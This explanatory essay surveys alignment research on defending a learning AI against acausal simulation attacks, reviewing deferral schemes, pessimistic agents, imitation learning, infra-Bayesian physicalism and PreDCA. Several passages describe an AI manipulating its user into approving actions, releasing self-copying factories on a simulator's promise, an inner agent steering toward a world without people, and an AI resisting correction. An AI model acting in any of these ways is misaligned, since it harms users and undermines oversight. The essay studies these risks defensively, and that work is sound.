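The two beliefs also differ in how much the AI thinks it could lose by being cautious. Claude's belief made harm seem unreal. If it had treated every target as real and been wrong, it would have lost only a point in an exercise, so it had little reason not to be cautious, whatever it believed. Anthropic made a similar judgement in July, when it said that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went were less than ideal regardless of what the model believed about its environment. Alpha has more reason to avoid caution, because it expects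 that its user would lose everything Beta has promised if it left the factories alone.

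## Can the AI be made to check with its user before it acts?

A designer could leave Alpha's beliefs unchanged and limit how it acts on them. Alpha might remain 99.9% sure that it lives in Beta's simulation but be unable to release the factories by itself.

An "approve" button wouldn't be enough, because Alpha could talk the user into pressing it. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a person also may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if she would never have stumbled into that sequence herself. Several designs therefore let the user decide and act herself, instead of showing her the AI's plan.

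### Handing over the controls

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that can hand any single decision to an adviser. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent sees both the action and its result.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, all equally probable. Each describes how the world responds to actions and how the adviser chooses hers. The agent then repeats these steps:

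1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis still on the list. If the adviser would never take that action under one of them, the agent hands her the decision.
3. It updates the probabilities on everything it sees, including her choices.
4. It deletes any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold, η. If it deletes the one it was following, it spends the remaining rounds taking only actions that she might take under every remaining hypothesis, and hands over when there are none.

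Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and that in every situation she has a greater than ε chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. She can otherwise be mediocre, so an agent that left every decision to her would be safe but might do badly.

This assumption solves the problem in the earlier example of two worlds that no policy can learn. Alpha lets the user decide, sees the user leave the factories alone, and rules out the simulation, because leaving them alone there would have been a trap.

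Beta does better by promising a reward. If leaving the factories alone only postpones the reward, a sensible adviser in the simulation might wait for a while, but each time she would release the factories with a probability above ε. If ε is 1%, each refusal lowers the odds of the simulation by at least 1%, so odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favor become even within about 690 refusals.

Kosoy's theorem uses a discount factor γ, just below 1, by which a reward loses value for each round of delay. The agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. On a scale from 0 to 1, and for γ close enough to 1, its regret under any hypothesis on the list is less than

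C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4) × (1 − γ)^(1/4).

Here N is the number of hypotheses, A is the number of actions, t measures the loss from mistakes that aren't traps, and C is a constant. With high probability, the number of handovers grows no faster than about (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on regret falls to a tenth and the limit on handovers rises about tenfold.

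The agent can eventually stop asking because it learns from each handover. It hands over to the adviser only when the hypotheses it still takes seriously differ on what she might do, and her choice is evidence about which of them is right.

The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the agent's parameters for a particular γ. The upper limit on regret also grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. A thousand hypotheses contribute a factor of more than 30,000.

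### Asking the user questions

In dialogic reinforcement learning, a later proposal by Kosoy, the AI also asks its user about the world and her values. It writes each question in a formal language and adds a translation into ordinary language. It has to argue for and against the translation so that she can judge whether it is accurate. She answers if she can. If she contradicts herself, the AI explains the contradiction and asks her to resolve it. If she changes her mind, her later answer counts.

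The questions themselves could manipulate the user, so Kosoy wants the AI to quantilize them, which means choosing at random from the better part of a fairly safe collection instead of searching for the best question. Suppose one in a million questions in the collection is manipulative, and the AI picks at random from the 1% that look most useful. Even if every manipulative question is in that 1%, the chance of picking one is one in 10,000. An AI that always asked the most useful-looking question might pick a manipulative one every time.

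Over 1,000 questions, the chance of at least one manipulative question could still reach almost 10%. Kosoy expects the AI to learn which questions are dangerous. She also assumes that finding a useful question takes much less searching than finding a malicious one.

The AI's physical actions start from a safe baseline, such as doing nothing or imitating a person, and move away from it as the AI learns. Kosoy also includes a confidence threshold, so the AI takes a risky action only if it is sufficiently sure the action is safe. Just before an irreversible step, the AI explains the trade-offs and asks the user for an answer it can commit to. It may predict her answers to less important questions instead of asking, but predicting this one would bring back the problem of the simulated user's consent.

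According to Kosoy, this would stop Beta because the AI's prior guarantees that doing nothing to the environment and asking quantilized questions is safe in the short term. The prior therefore excludes a hypothesis in which Beta threatens to ruin the user unless Alpha releases the factories by noon, because waiting would not be safe.

The guarantee is an assumption about the real world that can be false. For example, if a dam is about to burst, doing nothing may be the worst choice. Kosoy suggests that one might justify the assumption by arguing that a world where agents have lived for a long time is probably stable in the short term, even if dangerous in the long term.

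### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter's agent makes a shortlist of plausible hypotheses, adding the most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result under those hypotheses.

Suppose that Alpha considers three hypotheses and scores results from 0 to 1:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Release the factories | Leave them alone |
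|---|---|---|---|
| Beta rewards their release | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Beta punishes refusal | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| Alpha is on Earth | 10% | 0 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximised expected value would release the factories, because doing so has an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.42 for leaving them alone. With β at 95%, the shortlist must include all three hypotheses. Both plans then have a worst result of 0, so Alpha lets a trusted mentor decide. The mentor leaves the factories alone and no punishment follows, so Alpha drops the second hypothesis. Releasing the factories still has a worst result of 0, but leaving them alone now has a worst result of 0.6, so Alpha leaves them alone.

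If β had been 80%, the first two hypotheses would have filled the shortlist, and Alpha would have released the factories without asking.

The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. It randomly draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do if both were true. If that estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, the mentor decides. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking shrinks to zero. They give no limit on how many times it asks before then.

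Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is simple enough to detect, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*),

where *w* is the prior probability of the true world. The proof imagines a copy of that world in which all reward stops forever once the event happens, and *c* is the copy's prior probability divided by *w*. Until the event happens, the copy predicts everything as well as the true hypothesis does, so evidence can't make it less probable by comparison. If β is high enough, the copy stays on the shortlist and makes causing the event look worthless.

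This copy is much like Beta's simulation, since it matches Earth until the agent does something and then diverges from it, but here the divergence protects the user. The designers needn't describe the catastrophe or even know about it, but they need a mentor who won't cause it. They also need the true world to be among the agent's hypotheses, and its rewards to stay above a fixed positive level.

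Pessimism also discourages unprecedented good deeds. Everything Alpha does is new in some detail, but a prior that favours short descriptions makes *c* small for events that take many words to describe. A given β therefore rules out only new events that are fairly simple to describe, such as releasing a factory that copies itself.

### Copying the user

An imitator only needs to predict what its user would do, not what its actions will lead to. Beta could still attack it with a malign hypothesis about the user that predicts her choices correctly until she faces an important one.

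*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks for help when its leading models of the user disagree. A model counts as leading if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. The imitator's probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the user to act.

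Suppose that α is 5% and that Alpha has three models of its user:

| Model | Probability of the model | One factory with an off switch | No factory | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Very cautious | 30% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Malign | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

All three models make the shortlist. Their lowest probabilities for the three actions are 10%, 10% and 0%, so Alpha asks 80% of the time and never releases the factories itself. If it asks and she builds one factory with an off switch, the malign model's probability falls to about 1.7%, which takes it off the shortlist. If the same choice comes up again, the lowest probabilities from the two remaining models are 50%, 30% and 0%, so Alpha asks only 20% of the time.

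Suppose the malign model starts with a probability of 99.8% and the other two with 0.1% each. With α at 5%, only the malign model makes the shortlist. No other model can disagree with it, so Alpha never asks its user and releases the factories 80% of the time. With α at 0.05%, the other two models stay on the shortlist and Alpha behaves as it did at first.

If the true model of the user has a prior probability of *w*, Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays on the shortlist forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/*w*. They also limit how much the imitator asks. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over an endless future, the expected total is at most

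A × (24/*w* + 12)/α³.

With three actions, *w* at 0.1% and α at 0.001%, the true model has at least a 99% chance of staying on the shortlist. But the limit on asking is about 7 × 10^19, so an imitator could ask once a second for two trillion years without exceeding it. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether they could improve the dependence on α.

The toy experiment went much better. The imitator chose restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of how a human agent chose. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked an average of 487 times per run. A client wanted a recommendation in about three of every eight steps, so the imitator asked about 4% of the times it had to choose.

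Cohen and colleagues also prove that, as long as the true model stays on the shortlist, a disaster that would be extremely unlikely with the user in charge is unlikely with the imitator in charge. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the result, explains that the limit involves increasingly unlikely events rather than increasingly long times. The guarantee weakens as time passes, and it is strong only for things the user would almost never do.

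Imitation also limits what the AI can achieve. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy argued that people will need AIs powerful enough to defend them against dangerous ones, and that these AIs will need better models of the world and better plans than humans have. An AI that only did what its user might have done couldn't have designed Alpha's factories.

### How much disagreement should stop the AI?

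The numbers β, α and η all determine how improbable a hypothesis has to be before the AI can ignore it. Steven Byrnes, who had argued with Kosoy about the Holy One, similarly suggested that an AI with conflicting motives could look for another plan that seemed good in every way, or stop and ask. Kosoy replied that an AI that paused at every tiny conflict would always be pausing. But if the designers let it ignore small conflicts, she expects the malign hypotheses to outweigh the true one, because a Cartesian agent considers them astronomically more probable.

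Suppose Alpha needs to be 99.99% sure an action is safe before it takes it. If Beta's program is 10 bits shorter than the true one, Alpha is only 99.9% sure that it is in the simulation, so it asks. If Beta's program is 20 bits shorter, Alpha puts the chance that it is on Earth at about one in a million and goes ahead without asking. To withstand a program 100 bits shorter, Alpha would have to ask even when the chance of disaster was one in 10^30, so it could hardly do everyday tasks without asking.

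If Alpha's prior gave Earth a probability of 0.1% and η was 1%, Alpha would delete the true hypothesis the first time it checked. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by starting with equally probable hypotheses and setting η low enough that none is deleted immediately. The margins would still work if Beta's lead was small.

Designers could instead forbid certain actions, whatever the AI believes. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) points out that such methods usually require somebody to define the safe states or actions in advance. A rule against self-copying factories would stop this plan, but Beta could reward an action that nobody had thought to forbid.

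All these theorems also require the truth to be among the AI's hypotheses. If it isn't, the leading hypotheses can all make the same wrong prediction, and the AI won't ask. Cohen and colleagues admit that a computer model of a person will never match her exactly. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but haven't proved it.

Kosoy has suggested a partial remedy for the dialogic scheme. The AI would give a small prior probability to a world in which all its special assumptions are wrong and shutting down is by far the best thing to do. Evidence against the assumptions would make this world more probable. The AI would shut down if it thought the user, at any time when nobody had manipulated her, was likely enough to confirm that it was in such a world. Kosoy concedes that this wouldn't help if the user only recognised such a world after the catastrophe.

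### What is the theorem for?

The dialogic scheme is designed to achieve what Kosoy calls a subjective regret bound. Subjective regret, unlike ordinary regret, compares the AI with the policy that would best serve the user according to her own knowledge and beliefs. If she thinks Beta's simulation is absurd, releasing the factories is a terrible policy by that standard, no matter how convinced Alpha is.

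This could make the AI no better informed than its user. Kosoy's answer is to let the user's beliefs refer to calculations she can't do herself. For example, she might trust the result of a particular calculation of a bridge's strength, and the AI could carry it out for her.

Kosoy said that if an AI that merely tried to help were protected, the protection would come entirely from the prior. Shah agreed, but asked whether that wasn't equally true of a subjective regret bound.

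Kosoy answered that the research consists of three tasks. Researchers design a way for the AI to learn from its user, write down their assumptions about reality, and prove that the AI's subjective regret is reasonably low under those assumptions. Attempting the proof tests whether the design and the assumptions are enough, and a failed attempt can reveal what is missing. A proof can't show that the assumptions are true, so Kosoy would judge them using common sense and other sciences, such as physics, cognitive science and experimental machine learning.

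Shah wasn't sure the proof was necessary. He would be satisfied if someone wrote down assumptions that he found realistic and that captured what safety meant. But he expected that theorems about a complex world would usually need unrealistic assumptions.

In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy compared the goal to cryptography, where people trust some systems because of unproven conjectures that are strongly supported by evidence. A precise theory of agents could similarly replace vague arguments about whether a design is safe. Without such a theory, she warned, a trend in today's AIs may unexpectedly break down in more capable ones.

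Shah is right that the result depends mainly on the prior, but the proofs show how much they require of it. Kosoy's theorem shows that Alpha's adviser can be mediocre, as long as she avoids traps and sometimes makes the best choice. It also makes clear that the assumption to question is the equal probability of the listed hypotheses, which gives Beta no initial advantage.

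## Can the simulation hypothesis be kept out of the AI's beliefs?

Alpha can protect its user by asking her whenever its most probable hypotheses disagree, but only while Beta's lead is small. Kosoy thinks a robust defence probably has to remove the lead. She attributes the lead to the Cartesian standpoint, which makes bridge rules necessary.

### The trouble with starting from one's own camera

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives an example without an attacker. Somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black and then changes fundamentally. This hypothesis is almost as short as ordinary physics, because "all the pixels are black" takes only a few bits to specify in terms of the agent's inputs. A law of nature that mentioned a camera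 would be very long if written in terms of particles and fields, because a camera is a complicated physical object.

A hypothesis that the world changes as soon as Alpha releases the factories gets the same discount, even if it doesn't use Beta to explain the change.

Cartesian agents also can't learn from theories of their own origin. The theory of evolution gains support from explaining why we exist, and we can then use it to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it doesn't give a theory any credit for explaining that existence.

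### How a physicalist agent finds itself

Kosoy and Appel propose an agent whose hypotheses describe the whole universe from no particular point of view. Kosoy explained in a 2022 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast that the agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the universe where that code is running. The agent should then expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

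This requires a way to tell whether a universe is running a program. The test is whether the universe would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a program answers yes or no, and a hypothesis says that a lamp is green 90% of the time if the answer is yes and 20% of the time if it is no. The two distributions differ by 0.7, so the probability that the universe isn't running the program is at most 30%. If neither the lamp nor anything else depended on the answer, there would be no evidence that the program was running.

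The formal version has these parts:

- Γ is the set of all ways of assigning outputs to a list of programs. Most of these assignments are wrong. One might say that 7 × 9 is 42.
- Φ is the set of possible physical states or histories of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one can describe atoms and another quantum fields.
- Θ, the hypothesis itself, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ, for example that the number on a calculator's screen is whatever the program in the calculator outputs.

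An operation called the bridge transform then works out which programs are running by turning Θ into a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*), where *y* is an assignment from Γ, *x* is a physical history from Φ, and α is the set of assignments that *x* leaves open. If every assignment in α gives 63 for 7 × 9, something in the universe has computed 7 × 9. If some give 63 and others 42, nothing in the universe depends on the answer.

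A belief about triples belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions. First, it gives weight only to triples in which *y* is in α. Second, for any function *s* from Γ to Γ, replacing each *y* with *s*(*y*), discarding the triples in which *s*(*y*) is outside α, and then ignoring α gives a belief that Θ already allowed. In other words, you can freely change any output that the physical world doesn't reveal.

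The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name refers to how the agent handles ignorance. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a single probability distribution, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. In the interview, Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day. Its hypotheses include the right rule for the even days, but it wrongly treats the odd days as fair coin tosses. That error can stop an ordinary Bayesian agent from ever learning the rule for the even days. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the odd days unspecified. An agent that is part of the universe needs this option because it can't hold a full description of the universe, which is larger than the agent.

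Physicalist agents also value different things. Alpha's loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is, depends only on *y* and α, and so only on which programs run and what they output. To care about its user, Alpha would have to care about the computation that makes up her life, whether a brain or a computer runs it.

### Why Beta loses its lead

The search for Alpha's own code works the same way for every hypothesis, so no hypothesis needs bits to specify where to read Alpha's observations. In the invented figures used earlier, the program for Earth took 600 bits and Beta's took 590. Without the bits for reading the observations, Earth's takes 400 and Beta's takes 570, so Beta's program goes from 10 bits shorter than Earth's to 170 bits longer.

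Beta also gains nothing by running more copies. In the interview, Kosoy says that a physicalist agent doesn't care whether the universe runs it once or 80 times on the same input, because the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms might count as two copies, but it is unclear whether one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors counts as one or two. A trillion simulations of Alpha would therefore have no more influence than one, and the simulation counts that convinced Matolcsi's oracle would not convince a physicalist.

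If Beta doesn't know what Alpha will observe, it could run Alpha on every possible history. But then everything happens whatever Alpha does, so the simulation hypothesis would hardly affect Alpha's choice. Alpha also takes responsibility for an action only if the universe has run its code on every earlier stage of its history. If Beta saved effort by starting Alpha partway through its history with false memories, Alpha would disregard that simulation when choosing what to do.

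The attack is still possible, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge. If Beta's universe took 390 bits to describe and was certain to contain a simulation of Alpha, Beta would be 10 bits ahead again. Physicalism also doesn't weaken Beta's promises. A wonderful life for the simulated user counts as much as one on Earth, so Alpha would still be vulnerable to a large enough promise even if Beta were 10 bits behind. Kosoy and Appel expect only that malign hypotheses will no longer be overwhelmingly likely, which should give methods based on agreement among hypotheses a chance to work.

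### What is proved

Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists and that it adds information without changing the original belief about Γ and Φ. They also prove the rule used in the lamp example. Finally, they show that if a sharp boundary separates an agent from its environment and nothing in the environment simulates the agent, a physicalist agent judges policies just as a Cartesian one would.

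They don't prove that a physicalist agent learns well, and they don't define the simplicity prior it should use. Kosoy told Filan that the ideas support at least a simple guarantee. If the agent can run a harmless experiment that reveals which universe it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. But no such experiment exists before Beta's departure, so this guarantee wouldn't cover the attack.

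Kosoy also conjectures, more ambitiously, that physicalist agents will come to similar beliefs if they share a universe, can see what the others see and start from similar priors. A simulation that fooled Alpha forever would have to contain a detailed simulation of the user, so she should find the simulation hypothesis as plausible as Alpha does. Alpha could then never be convinced of anything that would be irrational for her to believe. Kosoy sees two gaps in this argument. Beta might simulate the user only roughly, as with the simulated users without headaches. The conjectured theorem might also require Alpha and the user to want similar things already, so using it to get Alpha to want what she wants would be circular.

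The framework also limited the values an agent could have. The bridge transform could never rule out that a program was running, since a more detailed description of the universe might reveal it. An agent that plans for the worst therefore gained nothing by trying to prevent a computation, and Kosoy and Appel had to assume that more computation is never worse than less. Under that assumption, no amount of suffering can make a world worse than an empty one. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the assumption by changing the transform so that it starts from the possibilities in which as little computation runs as the hypothesis allows. A physicalist AI can then treat a life of misery as something to prevent, as any AI that serves people would need to do.

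### PreDCA

In 2022 Kosoy built on this framework to propose PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal for aligned AI. A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The user is a precursor of Alpha because she could have left it switched off. Under the simulation hypothesis Beta is one too, because it could have decided not to run the simulation.

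For each hypothesis in its prior, the AI lists its own precursors. If any of them is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis as a probable attack. From the remaining hypotheses it identifies the human precursors, works out what they want, and acts on some combination of their wishes.

The AI picks the precursor who is causally closest to it, so that it serves one user instead of everyone who ever lived. It could consider what would happen if it acted at random, and measure how much information about those actions would reach each agent's senses and how soon. By this measure, somebody sitting at the screen would be much closer than somebody in another city. The AI also wouldn't benefit from manipulating what people want, because the changed people would not be its precursors and it would still have to serve the wishes they had before.

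The AI infers those wishes by looking for a utility function that is short and that the person serves unusually well. The score of a utility function *U* is

2^−K(*U*) ÷ (the chance that a random policy serves *U* at least as well as hers does).

Suppose that the goal of having a factory with an off switch takes 100 bits to describe, and that only one random policy in 2^150 would achieve it as well as the user's policy does. This goal's score is then 2^50. The opposite goal takes about as many bits to describe, but nearly any policy would achieve it as well as the user's does, so its score is only about 2^−100.

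One reader objected that the winning utility function might be one that rewards doing exactly what the user does. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe her behaviour and she has made 5,000 yes-or-no choices. If random policies are generated by a coin toss for each choice, the chance of matching her is 2^−5000, and this function scores 2^4000. Giving shorter policies more weight, as Kosoy and Appel suggest for a related measure of intelligence, fixes the problem. A policy that matches hers then turns up with a probability of about 2^−1000 or more, and the function scores no more than about 1. This weighting is part of Kosoy's answer to Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person values. Kosoy concedes that the wishes of imperfect agents will remain somewhat ambiguous.

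She also lists larger weaknesses. If a hypothesis explicitly includes Beta creating Alpha, supposing that Beta didn't do so contradicts the hypothesis, and the test for precursors doesn't work. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier that separates attackers from harmless agents. And once such an AI was confident that it had identified its user and the user's wishes, it would defer to the user only as much as those wishes required, so the user might not be able to correct a mistake.

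### Could training exclude every attack?

A critic of PreDCA suggested that simulators might arrange their world so that they, rather than the user, were causally closest to the AI. Kosoy answered that the simulation has to match everything the AI can see, including how the user responds to it, so Beta can't weaken the causal connection between the user and the AI. The critic replied that Beta could still change details the AI isn't sure about, such as parts of the user's brain, and so slightly delay the user's reactions. Kosoy thought a slight delay would make no difference. She was more concerned that Beta might simulate the user so roughly that the AI would no longer recognise the user as an agent.

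The critic then doubted that any training procedure could guarantee safety, because there are so many kinds of attack and so many hypotheses. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where some protocols resist every one of a vast number of possible attacks, provided their assumptions hold and certain well-supported conjectures are true. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem with the same kind of guarantee.

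The comparison with cryptography answers the objection that there are too many attacks to exclude, because a proof can cover attacks that nobody has listed. But cryptographers have precise definitions of what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking a code. PreDCA has no such definition of a malign precursor, so nobody can yet state the theorem that would need to be proved.

The critic also pointed out that a real AI might use complicated shortcuts to search for hypotheses, and that something with its own goals could arise in those shortcuts rather than in a hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that provably, or at least by a well-supported conjecture, converges to the right hypothesis. Nobody has such an algorithm for an AI as capable as Alpha. Steven Byrnes doubted that programmers would have such fine control over what an AI can believe. Kosoy answered that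 programmers write the code, and the code determines which hypotheses the AI can learn. This is true, but programmers can write the code without understanding which hypotheses it allows, and PreDCA needs an AI whose hypotheses somebody can inspect one by one.

### What became of the proposals

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, renames PreDCA "Physicalist Superimitation" and calls it a hypothesised protocol. She thought the programme was making good progress for the hours people had put in, but that most of the work remained. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the strongest objection to the framework, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extended it to quantum physics while calling it "still somewhat tentative".

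Very few people work on it. Kosoy's funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes a team of two, herself and Appel, who had spent about $400,000 in a year and wanted to hire a third researcher. The request raised nothing. It mentions Physicalist Superimitation as one candidate protocol, but the team's main focus is on more basic questions, such as how an agent can reason about its own thinking and avoid traps. The two papers Kosoy announced in 2025 were also about the general theory of learning.

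The protocol's successor is called computational superimitation. Kosoy hopes to build a superintelligent AI on it or a later version, but only once the theory is far more developed and researchers have tested its assumptions on small models. Even then, she would do so only if an unaligned superintelligence were about to emerge elsewhere and its makers refused to pause. She also supports a worldwide moratorium that would bind her own group. No theorem from physicalism or its successors yet rules out an acausal attack.

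### Leaving simulators out by hand

A designer would find it hard to write a prior that contains no simulators. The program for Beta's universe lists only laws and a starting state, and no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will eventually produce someone like Beta. To pick out the dangerous universes, the designer would have to do metacosmology, as the Holy One did. Doing it well might take a superhuman AI, which would be exposed to the attack while it worked. Beta could also predict which features the designer would exclude and avoid them.

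A speed prior removes the need to identify simulators, but Kosoy expects the attack to still work, because Alpha can reason about Beta without simulating it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that agents with such priors usually still need far too much computation to be practical. Researchers do have fast methods for some priors, but those priors assume that the world contains no traps, and they can't represent anything as complicated as the real world.

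The designer could also forbid the belief by giving the simulation hypothesis a probability of zero. No evidence could raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, but banning one program leaves others that make the same predictions. Suppose the designer forbids Beta's 590-bit program, and a reworded version takes 595 bits. The reworded version is still 5 bits shorter than the program for Earth, so Alpha is 97% sure of it. The ban would have to cover every hypothesis in which the world changes to suit somebody's purposes, even if Alpha thinks of that somebody as a god or a hidden law of nature.

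A ban that broad would also exclude some true beliefs. Developers test AIs in simulated worlds, and an AI that could never believe it was in one would often misunderstand its situation.

### Making the thought unpleasant

Byrnes would change the AI's motivation rather than its prior. The AI would learn a concept of "rethinking the nature of reality because of arguments about who might be simulating me" and find anything that fits it aversive. When such thinking was also attractive, for instance because a user had asked for help with philosophy, the AI would stop and ask what to do, and the answer would refine its concept.

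Kosoy objected to stopping whenever motives conflict because malign hypotheses would win any conflict small enough to ignore. The aversion partly avoids this problem. It depends on the subject of a thought, not its probability, so a lead of 100 bits wouldn't help Beta if Alpha never worked through the argument. The aversion also seems closer to what developers can do now, since they already train models to avoid certain subjects.

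But the aversion has to cover forms of the argument that nobody has thought of, and a Cartesian prior might favour Beta's predictions without Alpha thinking explicitly about simulators. Kosoy could imagine training an AI this way but said it wasn't trivial. Byrnes himself thought the approach might be good enough for a superhuman AI that helps people build a better one, though perhaps not for a final superintelligence.

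### Could Alpha discover physicalism by itself?

Kosoy thinks a Cartesian agent could learn physicalism, but she and Appel explain why this would be slow. To state physicalism in Cartesian terms, a hypothesis has to include the agent's own source code, which is long for an intelligent agent. The agent therefore gives physicalism a low prior probability and needs a lot of data to learn it. Kosoy told Filan that a Cartesian agent with a computer might do better if it could run a short version of its own code.

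Kosoy suspects that Alpha would do so by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist agent. This inner agent would reason about the universe as a whole and supply Alpha with predictions, and its goal might be something like getting Alpha to assign it as high a probability as possible. It would have to be simpler than Alpha to run inside it, so its predictions would be somewhat worse. She speculates that people do physics in a similar way, which could be why we took so long to give up the idea that the Earth is at the centre of the universe.

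An inner agent of this kind might recognize that Beta's simulation isn't real, but it wouldn't share Alpha's wish to help the user. For example, if it wanted above all for its predictions to be right, it might steer Alpha towards a world that is easy to predict, such as one in which no people are left. Kosoy calls this a move out of the frying pan and into the fire, though she hasn't worked out a detailed example. This risk is one reason she would rather build an agent that is physicalist from the start.
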